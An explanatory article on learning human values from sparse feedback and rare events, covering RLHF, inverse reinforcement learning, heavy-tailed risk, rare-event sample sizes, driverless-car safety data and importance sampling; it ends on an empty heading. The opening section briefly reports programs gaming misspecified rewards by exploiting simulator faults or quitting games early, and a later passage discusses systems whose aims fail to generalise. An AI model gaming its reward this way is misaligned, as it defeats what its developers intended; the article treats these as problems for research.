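# Learning human values from sparse feedback and rare events

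## What is value learning, and in what ways can its feedback be sparse?

In value learning, an artificial intelligence (AI) system tries to work out what people want from evidence such as their choices, ratings and corrections, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote in advance. Writing such a goal is harder than it sounds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The goal has to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula will often give unwanted behaviour a high score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists cases of this kind, including programs that exploit faults in a simulator and programs that quit a game early to escape a penalty.

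Much of what people care about, especially health and safety, depends on rare events or delayed effects, and their everyday feedback carries little information about either. Researchers call such feedback "sparse", a word that covers at least four different problems.

### Reward, return and value

Most work on value learning uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes the basic loop in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step the program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings then move to a new state and return a single number, the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase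 the reward.

One of the textbook's examples is an office robot that collects empty drink cans. Its battery is either high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. Most of the time the reward is zero.

What training should increase is the total over time, which goes by the name of return:

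G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step after the first. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on the hundredth step adds about 0.37 to the return.

A value function is a learned estimate of the return to expect from a given state under a given policy. A state's value can differ sharply from its immediate reward. A robot on its way to the charger receives no reward at that moment, but its state has high value because a charged robot can collect more cans. In the textbook's *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto stress that value is much harder to determine than reward, because the environment supplies rewards directly while the agent has to estimate value from long sequences of experience. The simplest method is to average the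 returns that followed each visit to a state. This average approaches the true value as the number of visits grows, but a rare state provides few visits to average over.

Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that "value" means a forecast of future reward in reinforcement learning but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of AI alignment, and that papers do not always distinguish the two. A system's value function can forecast reward accurately even if that reward leaves out most of what people value.

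### Learning a reward from behaviour

In chess the reward is known: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. For most human purposes nobody can write such a list, so the learner has to infer the reward from people. One way is to watch what they do. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates it with an expert who supplies example routes through a city. A program that merely copies the expert learns which way to turn at the junctions in the examples. Inverse reinforcement learning aims at the reasons behind the turns, which could also guide a driver at a junction the expert never reached. Methods differ, but a common version runs as follows:

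1. Record what people do in each situation.
2. Guess a reward function, for instance a set of weights on travel time, distance and hills.
3. Compute the policy that this reward would produce.
4. Compare that policy with the recorded behaviour, adjust the weights to narrow the gap, and go back to step 3. If the recorded drivers climb fewer hills than the computed policy does, the weight on hills goes down.

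The method works at scale. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published use. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

The central difficulty in value learning is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust show how to construct them. For a driver choosing routes through a city, one can start with the true reward, add a bonus for actions that lead into a particular district, and subtract that bonus, adjusted for discounting, when the driver leaves. The changes cancel, so the best routes stay the same and no number of recorded trips can distinguish the two rewards. But if a flood closes the road into the district, turning towards it still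 earns the bonus, which is never subtracted because the driver never enters or leaves. The altered reward then favours different routes from the true one. Records from ordinary days can therefore leave it unclear what people would want on an extraordinary one. Observing the same person in two environments that respond to actions in sufficiently different ways can determine the reward up to a constant, but only if the data include the second environment.

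Kaufmann and colleagues add more practical limits. Someone has to be able to demonstrate the task well, the learner struggles to do better than its demonstrator, and people often do not behave as they would want a machine to behave.

### Learning a reward from judgements

The other main way is to let the machine act and ask people what they think of the result. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano and colleagues, then at the companies OpenAI and DeepMind and working with simulated robots and Atari video games, ran three processes side by side:

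1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that a second program, the reward model, predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip of each pair.
3. The reward model trains on these choices, so that its scores predict which clip the person will prefer.

The reward model saves human labour. These agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having a person score all of it would be, in the paper's words, "prohibitively expensive". With a reward model providing the scores, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Each experiment with human judges took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

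Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same idea to GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate, using a set of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the system's answers to prompts from a set of 33,000, and those rankings trained a reward model. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the system to score higher on the reward model, using 31,000 prompts without human labels. The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. Ouyang and colleagues note that the system learned the stated preferences (what people say they want when asked) of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers. Inverse reinforcement learning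 instead uses revealed preferences, which are what people's choices seem to show they want.

Comparisons and demonstrations are only two kinds of feedback, and each kind has gaps. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) compares several. A demonstration constrains the reward only along the path the expert took. A comparison ranks two alternatives but doesn't settle trade-offs beyond them. A rating ranks behaviour without recording how strongly the person feels. When a supervisor hits the stop button, the learner finds out that something was unacceptable but not what would have been better. Baur and colleagues treat all of these as evidence about one hidden reward function, and in their tests the combination recovered the reward better than any single type.

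### Four meanings of "sparse"

In reinforcement learning, a sparse reward is usually one that is zero or uninformative on almost every step or in almost every episode (one complete run, such as a game). The can-collecting robot is a mild case. Ecoffet and André (2021), in *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, study a harsher one, in which an agent looks for a partner to cooperate with, most candidates will refuse whatever it offers, and an episode holds at most one positive reward. When willing partners are rare, the agent gets little of the gradient information that many training methods use to decide which way to adjust a policy.

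Delay is a separate problem from sparsity. A clinic might advise 10,000 patients on their blood pressure and measure every patient's kidney function ten years later. The feedback is plentiful, since every patient yields an informative number, but it arrives too late to improve the advice the clinic gives in the meantime. Ten years of other treatment and ordinary life also affect each reading.

Feedback can also be sparse about rare events, meaning events of low probability that have a large effect on total value. The usual example is the failure of a well-built autonomous system. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, note that the probability of failure in safety-critical work is so small that running the system and counting failures is an inefficient way to measure it. *FIRE* (2022), a paper on failures in edge computing,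 where services run on machines close to their users, also requires in its definition that the failures, taken together, have enough impact on reward or cost. This sort of sparsity is easy to overlook because the rest of the feedback may be dense and prompt. A learner can receive a useful reward at every step for months and settle on a stable average, yet have no information about the event that determines whether its policy is any good.

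Finally, human labels can be few because they cost money. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that one human comparison costs $1.30, at the low end of what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. At that price, $1,000 buys 769 comparisons. A comparison that AI models generate and judge costs one to two cents. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, and the buyer throws away much of the first batches while the instructions are still being worked out. Money relieves this problem more directly than the other three, and cheap AI labels relieve it further. At every budget where Banerjee and colleagues trained on both sources, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data. But their tests covered helpfulness and summarisation, so they don't show whether an AI judge would detect a rare and serious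 error.

These problems often occur together, as in chess, where a program's reward is both mostly zero and late. But they can also occur separately, and a very common example is a language model writing an answer. Each token (a word or part of one) counts as an action, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) explains that the reward typically comes only at the end of the complete text. An answer of 300 tokens thus gets 299 zeros and one score. This is extremely sparse per token, but it is less of a problem than it looks, because every answer gets a score as soon as it is finished, and the score separates better answers from worse ones. The learner still has to work out which tokens contributed to the score.

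### A health assistant

A hypothetical health assistant illustrates the rare-event problem, using numbers invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The assistant is an AI system that holds a great many conversations with the public about medical questions. In ordinary conversations, a good answer is worth about 1 unit more than a mediocre one because it is clearer or saves somebody a trip to the pharmacy. In 1 conversation out of 10,000, such as one where a user describes chest pain as indigestion, a wrong answer reduces value by 50,000 units. These numbers are not estimates of how often real assistants meet such cases or fail in them.

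Averaged over all 10,000 conversations, the critical case is worth 50,000 ÷ 10,000 = 5 units per conversation, five times the ordinary difference of 1. Suppose a polished assistant gives a better answer than a plain one in every ordinary conversation, but gives the wrong answer in the critical case, which the plain assistant gets right. Over 10,000 conversations, the polished assistant gains about 10,000 units relative to the plain one and loses 50,000, so it ends up about 40,000 units behind, or 4 per conversation. Yet anyone who compared the two one conversation at a time would prefer the polished assistant 9,999 times out of 10,000.

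So far the example is sparse in only one sense, because it assumes that the developer learns the true value of each conversation promptly and for free. A real developer would also face the other three problems. Users might leave one satisfaction score at the end of a long exchange. The heart attack might happen days later and appear in hospital records that the developer never sees. A doctor who could recognise the wrong answer would probably charge far more than $1.30 to read it. Even at $1.30 each, the 769 labels that $1,000 buys would most likely include no critical conversation.

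## How much of what people value depends on rare events?

The hypothetical health assistant's one wrong answer in 10,000 does more harm than all its other answers do good, but that result follows from invented numbers. The example matters in practice only if real values depend on rare events to a similar degree. Records of fires, disasters and epidemics suggest that this is true of some values but not of many others.

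John Wentworth makes a strong claim for the importance of rare events in *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. He imagines a fire insurance company with revenue of $2.5 million a month. Its claims are low in most months, but they reach $5 million about once a year and $25 million about once a decade. In general, the company faces claims of around N million dollars every N^1.5 months. Wentworth says its expected monthly profit is minus infinity, because very large claims are common enough to make the average claim infinite even though each claim is finite.

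After each big fire, the company then finds a way to prevent that kind of fire. The once-a-year claims disappear within a few years and the once-a-decade claims within a few decades, until 95% of the fires are gone. But fires of different sizes tend to have different causes, so the rarest and largest are as likely as before, and the expected profit in Wentworth's example is still minus infinity. Wentworth concludes that when most of the value lies in the tail, fixing problems as they come up cannot secure it. If that is right, it is a problem for value learning, because learning from feedback largely means fixing problems as they come up.

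### Checking the arithmetic

The natural reading of Wentworth's rule is that a claim of at least N million dollars arrives every N^1.5 months. This fits his other figures: the rule gives about $5 million for 12 months and $24 million for 120. Claims of this kind follow a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a claim exceeds x is

P(claim > x) = x^(−a)

where x is measured in multiples of the smallest claim. The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means a heavier tail, so that extreme outcomes contribute more of the total or the variance. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the conditions under which the usual statistics break down. The variance is infinite if a is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite if a is 1 or less. (Newman's own exponent describes the probability density, which makes it larger by 1.) At a = 1.5, the insurer's claims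 have an infinite variance but a finite mean.

The error probably comes from mixing up the two exponents. Wentworth's note on the mathematics correctly gives an infinite mean for a density proportional to 1/x^k with k between 1 and 2. But a tail exponent of 1.5 corresponds to k = 2.5, which is outside that range. Setting k = 1.5 does give an infinite mean, but the tail exponent is then 0.5, and claims of $25 million or more would arrive every five months instead of once a decade.

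If the rule holds for all claims from $1 million upwards, the company expects to pay a/(a − 1) = 3 million dollars a month. It loses half a million a month on average, which a 20% rise in premiums would cover. But because the variance is infinite, a few decades of records can give a very misleading average.

How much of the total comes from the largest events also depends on the exponent. The fraction of claims above x is q = x^(−a). When the mean is finite, those claims account for x^(−(a−1)) of the total cost. Combining the two expressions to remove x gives the share that belongs to the top fraction q:

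share = q^(1 − 1/a)

| Tail exponent a | Mean | Variance | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | finite | finite | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | finite | infinite | 32% | 10% |
| 1.5 | finite | infinite | 46% | 22% |
| 1.1 | finite | infinite | 81% | 66% |
| 1 or less | infinite | infinite | approaches 100% as the data grow | approaches 100% as the data grow |

Given these shares, Wentworth's conclusion holds for heavier tails than the one in his example. Suppose the company prevents the smallest 95% of its fires. At a = 1.5, the remaining 5% account for 37% of the original cost, or about $1.1 million a month. The company goes from losing $0.5 million a month to making $1.4 million, so fixing problems as they come up works rather well. At a = 1.1, the expected cost starts at $11 million a month, and preventing the smallest 95% still leaves $8.4 million, far more than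 the company earns.

### How heavy are real tails?

An exponent of 1.5 is realistic for fires. Statisticians often test their methods on 2,167 large Danish fire insurance claims from 1980 to 1990. *Asymptotic Properties of the Partition Function and Applications in Tail Index Inference* (2013) estimates an exponent of about 1.4 for these claims, and *Robust M-Estimation for Spliced Power-Law Models Under Cusp-Type Non-Regularity* (2026) estimates about 1.7. With exponents in that range, the top 1% of claims accounts for roughly 15 to 26% of the total.

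Catastrophes often have much heavier tails. The published estimates collected in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) include tail exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and cyber losses, around 0.7 for some windstorms, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. Some fire losses from a Belgian reinsurance broker have an exponent of about 1. *The Long Tail of Disaster* (Downey) ranks 125 very costly disasters and finds that doubling the rank roughly halves the cost, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.

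Insurers have misjudged such tails at great expense. Milliman's *Making the uninsurable insurable* reports that after the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California, insurers concluded that they had underestimated how heavy the tail of losses was. By January 1995, companies with 93% of the state's home insurance market had restricted new policies or stopped writing them. The crisis ended only when California set up its own earthquake insurer.

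Baumann (2021), in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, proposes that extremes dominate if the worst 1% of outcomes account for more than half of the expected total. A Pareto distribution passes this test only if its exponent is below about 1.18. The Danish fires fail it, while nuclear accidents and cyber losses pass easily. Baumann looks at wars, natural disasters and crime and finds moderate support for focusing on the worst cases. War deaths seem to have a heavy tail, but it isn't obvious whether the worst crimes do more harm in total than the common ones.

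The health assistant is an extreme case by this standard, because one conversation in 10,000 accounts for 83% of what is at stake. A Pareto distribution would need an exponent of about 1.02 to put that much into its top ten-thousandth. With an exponent of 1.5, the top ten-thousandth holds less than 5%.

### Bounded losses and reliability thresholds

Commenters on Wentworth's post object that real losses have a limit, since an insurer never owes more than the sum of its policy limits. One commenter imagines a $10 billion fire that burns down every building the insurer covers. Under Wentworth's rule, such a fire would happen about once in 83,000 years.

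A limit on claims makes the mean finite, but how much it helps depends on the exponent. At a = 1.5, capping claims at $10 billion lowers the expected cost only from $3 million a month to $2.98 million. At a = 1, the cap reduces the expected cost from infinity to about $10 million a month, which is still four times the company's revenue.

Data on pandemics show the same thing. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that each killed more than 1,000 people. The death tolls look like samples from a distribution with an infinite mean, but the true mean must be finite because no disease can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore fitted a model with the world's population as its upper limit. They estimated a mean of 7 million deaths per epidemic, compared with an average of 4.9 million in the recorded death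 tolls. The historical average therefore probably understates the risk, even with a limit on deaths.

Another commenter doubts that a power law is the right model and suggests a reliability threshold instead. A product that fails 0.1% of the time might win 1% of its potential market, one that fails 0.01% of the time might win half, and one that fails 0.001% of the time might win nearly all of it. On this view, testing and repair can secure the value if they get the failure rate below a threshold, which varies by product. Big technology companies release software full of bugs, fix problems as they appear and still create a lot of value. Wentworth accepts this, but replies that if even one bug in a hundred killed somebody, lawsuits would have put those companies out of business years ago.

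Wentworth's earlier post, *Value of the Long Tail*, fits the threshold model better than the story of the insurer does. Wentworth guesses that a self-driving car that needs human help on one trip in 100 provides less than 10% of the value of a fully self-driving one, and perhaps less than 1%, because somebody still has to sit behind the wheel. He met the same problem at a mortgage company. Software could handle about 90% of the approval conditions, but most loans had something odd about them, such as income from a side job or an ex-spouse on the title, and a person had to step in. Driverless taxis now carry passengers, with remote staff on call, so some thresholds of this kind seem reachable.

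A capable AI system might also deal correctly with rare cases it has never met. One commenter argues that any system able to cause a catastrophe on purpose would have to generalise very well, since it would have no earlier catastrophe of that kind to learn from, and that such a system should therefore handle other rare cases too. The commenter admits that this argument could fail if a system's abilities generalise but its aims do not. Wentworth thinks this is roughly the right counterargument. He adds that a system can have a good model of what people want without being built to act on it, and that better prediction alone would not fix this. Experiments can test part of this disagreement by checking whether good behaviour carries over from low stakes to high ones.

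### Many unrelated corner cases

In reply to the point about limits, Wentworth concedes that losses are finite, except for threats to humanity's survival. In most real systems, he says, the trouble comes from "large numbers of unrelated rare events", each with serious but limited consequences. His example is a car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new kind of failure. He counts 100^6, or a trillion, possible kinds, but this includes each set of six many times, in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets, which is still far too many failures to fix one at a time. But as a commenter points out, a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely. The commenter's example of a real failure is a car that mistakes a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one.

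The important factor is therefore how the total risk is divided among different kinds of failure. If the health assistant's critical conversation is always one in which a user describes chest pain as indigestion, a single fix removes all the risk. Now suppose there are 1,000 kinds of emergency, each of which comes up once in 10 million conversations and does the same damage. The total risk is unchanged, but fixing the chest-pain answer removes only a thousandth of it.

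Word frequencies are an intermediate case. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, 135 words make up half of a large collection of American English text. Those words are 0.27% of the vocabulary, so nearly 50,000 others make up the remaining half. If an AI system's failures followed the same pattern, fixing the 135 most common types would remove half of the failures, and removing the rest would take tens of thousands more fixes.

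The Center uses this example to argue that a heavy tail need not mean a few causes dominate. In 2007 the richest 1% of Americans owned 35% of the country's wealth, but they were about three million people who had made their money in many different ways. The worst 1% of outcomes could have causes just as varied. If so, a measure that helps a little against many causes may do more good than one aimed at the single worst cause. For the insurer, a faster fire brigade would be such a measure, because it limits damage whatever started the fire.

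Wentworth also warns that preventing small fires removes the "warning bells" for large ones. A commenter asks why it would, if the small fires have nothing to do with the large ones. The objection seems right, because small fires can only warn of large ones if they have something in common, and then preventing the small ones should also teach the company something about preventing the large ones.

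### Everyday wellbeing

Much of what makes a life go well is common and undramatic, such as sleeping well, enjoying work and spending evenings with friends. The harm one event can do to one person is also roughly limited to taking away or ruining the years that person has left. The heaviest tails tend to appear where a single event can hurt many people at once. AI Safety Book's *Why is it difficult to plan responses to tail events in advance?* contrasts shark attacks, which cannot grow to affect large numbers of people, with forest fires, which spread from tree to tree. Cirillo and Taleb likewise separate pandemics from heart attacks and car accidents, whose totals build up from many separate events.

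A heart attack is rare for any one patient, but a health service treats them routinely. An AI system with millions of users will likewise come across many heart attacks, and can learn from them if somebody records how each case turned out.

Small everyday problems can outweigh rare disasters over a lifetime. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that back pain takes away 1 unit of wellbeing every day for 40 years, or 14,600 units in total. A 1% chance of an accident that takes away 100,000 units is an expected loss of only 1,000. Other numbers would reverse the result, and there seems to be little direct evidence on how much of an ordinary person's wellbeing depends on each.

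Small, frequent benefits can also depend on how well rare situations are handled. In *Value of the Long Tail*, the main benefit of a self-driving car is a free hour every weekday, roughly the time an American worker spends commuting. People get that hour only if the car handles rare situations so reliably that nobody has to watch the road.

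## How much data does it take to estimate the value of a rare event?

When rare events account for much of the value, a learner has to know how often they happen and how much harm they do. The simplest way to estimate both is to average over many observed cases. The number of cases needed, which we can calculate with basic statistics, is often impractically large. Simulators and data on the steps that lead up to an event can both reduce it a great deal.

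### The number of events matters

Suppose an event has probability p and someone observes n independent cases. The expected number of events is np. The actual number varies around np with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), which is very close to √(np) when p is small. Dividing this by np gives the typical relative error of the estimated probability:

relative error ≈ √(np) / np = 1/√(np)

The error therefore depends on the number of events observed, regardless of how many cases it takes to find them. With about 100 events, the estimate is typically within 10% of the truth, and with 25 events it is within 20%. Halving the error takes four times as much data. In a safety engineering example from Corso and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion runs, so estimating its failure rate to within 10% takes 100 billion runs.

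In the health assistant example, a critical error of 50,000 units in 1 conversation out of 10,000 costs 5 units on average. The standard deviation of the cost from one conversation to the next is much larger:

√(50,000² × 1/10,000) = 500 units

The average over n conversations has a typical error of 500/√n. Reducing that to 1 unit takes 250,000 conversations, of which about 25 will be critical. The estimate will still be off by more than 1 unit about a third of the time. Getting within 1 unit 95% of the time takes about 960,000 conversations, which would cost about $1.25 million at the crowdworker price of $1.30 per label.

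Everyday quality takes far less data to measure than the value of a rare event. If the benefit of a good ordinary answer has a standard deviation of 2 units, 400 conversations are enough to estimate the average benefit to within 0.1.

Small samples also tend to give estimates that are too low, even though the estimates are correct on average. A sample of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing no critical case, which makes the estimated loss zero. If one does come up, the estimate is 50 units, ten times the true figure. People who learn odds from their own experience have a similar problem.

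Making the assistant safer means that its failure rate takes more data to estimate, but its average loss takes less. Suppose it now gives the wrong answer in a tenth of critical cases, or 1 conversation in 100,000. Estimating the failure rate to within 20% then takes 2.5 million conversations instead of 250,000. But the average loss has fallen to 0.5 units, and estimating it to within 1 unit takes only 25,000 conversations. A developer who wants to know whether failures outweigh the everyday benefits needs the loss in units, so the safer assistant is easier to assess for that purpose.

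All of this assumes that every critical error is equally harmful. If the harm has a heavy-tailed distribution, estimating its average takes more data. For example, insurance claims with a tail exponent of 1.5 have infinite variance, and the typical error of their average shrinks with the cube root of the number of claims instead of the square root. Halving the error then takes eight times as much data instead of four.

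### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A developer who has seen no failures would estimate the failure rate at zero, which is probably too low. But a clean record does put a limit on the rate. The probability of seeing no events in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n cases without an event, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the event's probability is below about 3/n, a bound known as the rule of three.

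By this rule, 1,000 conversations without a failure show only that the health assistant fails less than 0.3% of the time. At a loss of 50,000 units per failure, that still allows an average loss of up to 150 units per conversation, compared with an everyday gain of 1. To show that the average loss is smaller than the everyday gain, the developer must establish that the failure rate is below 1 in 50,000, which takes 150,000 conversations without a failure.

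The best-known use of this calculation concerns driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

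Kalra and Paddock call this a lower bound, because real cars will have some fatal crashes. They also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and how far it must drive to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer than human drivers if it is 20% safer.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
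| Rate no higher than the human one, after no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 8.8 billion miles come from the relative-error formula. Estimating the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Proving a smaller improvement takes even more driving. If driverless cars reduce deaths by 5%, Kalra and Paddock calculate that proving it would take 215 billion miles.

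### What driverless cars have shown since

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it could be impossible to measure the safety of driverless cars accurately until a great many are on the road. That is roughly what has happened. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. This implies about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers.

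With only three events, a standard 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a large improvement. Kalra and Paddock's figure of billions of miles applies to showing that a car is slightly safer than a human driver. Showing that a car is much safer takes far less data.

More frequent events give more precise figures. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, enough to estimate the rate with a typical error of 12 or 13%.

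Deaths remain harder to measure. Waymo's total is very close to 275 million miles, but that distance is enough to show a death rate below the human one only if the record has no deaths, and Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. Testers also have to decide which deaths to count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports an August crash in Dallas in which, according to the police, another car hit the man first. Counting a single death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

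Large fleets make some of these distances practical. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's total up to March was over 220 million miles, so the fleet added about 50 million in three months. At that pace, 275 million miles would take less than a year and a half, but 8.8 billion would take more than 40 years. Analysts cited by Quartz caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Adding up miles over several years also treats the cars as one unchanging system, although developers keep improving the software. Kalra and Paddock point out that confirming each improvement statistically would take many millions more miles.

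### Sampling the rare case on purpose

A simulator can generate rare events without waiting for them to happen by chance. Importance sampling draws rare cases more often than they really occur, then weights each case to correct the result. The weight is the case's true probability divided by the probability with which the simulator draws it.

Suppose the health assistant's developer uses a simulator in which half of all conversations are critical. Each critical conversation gets a weight of 1/10,000 ÷ 1/2 = 1/5,000, so its cost of 50,000 units counts as 10. An ordinary conversation involves no critical error and counts as 0. The average is still 5 units, but the standard deviation falls from 500 to 5. Reducing the typical error to 1 unit now takes 25 conversations instead of 250,000.

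This saving depends on the developer already knowing the true probability of a critical conversation, which is part of the weight. If critical conversations are really twice as common as the developer assumes, the estimated cost will be half what it should be, and running more simulations will not correct it. Corso and colleagues also note that, for the estimate to be correct on average, the simulator must have some chance of producing every case in which a failure is possible. A type of emergency that it never produces adds nothing to the estimated cost, which is a serious limitation if the risk is spread over a thousand types.

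### Rare events in reinforcement learning

Importance sampling becomes more complicated when an agent takes many actions in a row. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, combined it with temporal-difference learning, or TD learning. A TD learner updates its value function after every step, without waiting for the complete return. It moves the estimated value V(s) of the current state towards the reward r it has just received plus the discounted value of the next state s′:

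V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is a small number that sets the size of the update. If a rare event follows state s once in a million visits, the learner needs many millions of visits before V(s) reflects it properly. The method of Frank and colleagues works as follows:

1. Divide the environment's behaviour into a normal part, f, and a rare part, g. With a small probability ε, a rare event determines the next state. Otherwise the next state depends on the agent's action a in the usual way: p(s′|s, a) = (1 − ε) f(s′|s, a) + ε g(s′|s).
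2. In the simulator, replace ε with a higher probability, ε̂, and leave f and g as they are.
3. After each step, calculate the weight w. It is ε/ε̂ if a rare event has just happened and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if not.
4. Update the value function with the weighted outcome: V(s) ← V(s) + α[w(r + γV(s′)) − V(s)].
5. Keep a running estimate of how much rare events contribute to the value of the state, T, and how much normal steps contribute, U. Set ε̂ to |T| / (|T| + |U|) and go back to step 3.

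The last step makes the simulator produce rare events in proportion to their share of the value. The health assistant's critical case contributes 5 units per conversation and ordinary quality contributes 1, so the simulator would make about five in six conversations critical. The method starts with ε̂ at one half and never lets it reach 0 or 1, so the simulator keeps producing both rare and ordinary steps.

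Frank and colleagues define rare-event states as those where the agent's own actions cannot lead to them under normal conditions, the environment can force the agent into them, and ignoring them would make the value of at least one state badly wrong.

The first experiment used small random environments with ten ordinary states and one rare state, which the agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering at each step. An ordinary step earned a reward of about 1, and entering the rare state earned about 10,000. Plain TD learning received 2,300 times as much experience as the new method but still produced worse estimates. The new method did nearly as well as an older algorithm that needs full control over the simulator's transition probabilities.

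A second experiment simulated a telecommunications network linking ten cities with nine connections. Each connection failed about once every four years, for around 12 hours. With no spare connections, any failure cut off part of the network and led to heavy penalties. The method settled on a rate of one failure per connection every 54 days, about 27 times the true rate, and quickly reached a stable estimate of the network's value. Plain TD learning eventually reached the same value, but its estimates fluctuated widely for a long time, and each training episode simulated ten years of traffic.

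The method needs a simulator with an adjustable rate of rare events. It also needs the true probability ε, which Frank and colleagues expect would often be hard to learn from data. It assumes that rare events happen independently of what the agent does, which is reasonable for a broken cable or a user who has a heart attack for unrelated reasons, but wrong for a driverless car that causes a crash or an assistant whose advice gradually persuades a patient to stop taking a medicine. The method also only evaluates a given policy. Finding a better one requires exploration and working out which actions deserve the credit.

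### Searching for failures

Later methods deal with failures that depend on the agent by letting a second program control the surroundings. For a driverless car, this program might choose how a pedestrian moves and how noisy the sensors are. It learns to choose conditions that lead to failures, and importance weights correct for how unlikely those conditions are.

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested such a method on an agent that had to cross a small grid without getting stuck or stepping into lava. The agent failed about 4 times in 1,000. Plain sampling needed 78,300 steps on average to reach a stable estimate, while the new method needed 8,884. Failures in this test were fairly common by safety standards, so plain sampling was still workable.

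If failures are extremely rare, the second program may never find one to learn from. Corso and colleagues' algorithms therefore start with a looser definition of failure. They run a batch of simulations, rank the runs by how close each came to failing, treat the worst few as failures and make similar runs more likely in the next batch. The definition tightens until only real failures count. Ranking the runs requires a graded measure of danger, such as the distance between a car and a pedestrian. A search can also keep returning to one type of failure and miss the others, so the algorithms learn several sampling strategies at once. In tests on a simulated pendulum balanced by a controller, they used fewer runs than plain sampling and gave more accurate estimates.

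Long sequences cause another problem, because the weights of the individual steps multiply. If each of 100 steps has a weight of either 0.9 or 1.1, the weight of the whole sequence can range from about 0.00003 to nearly 14,000. A few sequences with huge weights can dominate the estimate, which brings back the instability that importance sampling was supposed to remove. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) avoids the multiplication by weighting individual states. It trains a neural network to estimate how much more or less often each state occurs in the real system than in the altered one. In simulations of jobs waiting at two servers in a row, this method estimated how often the queues overflow with smaller errors than the standard method.

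### Linking neighbouring states

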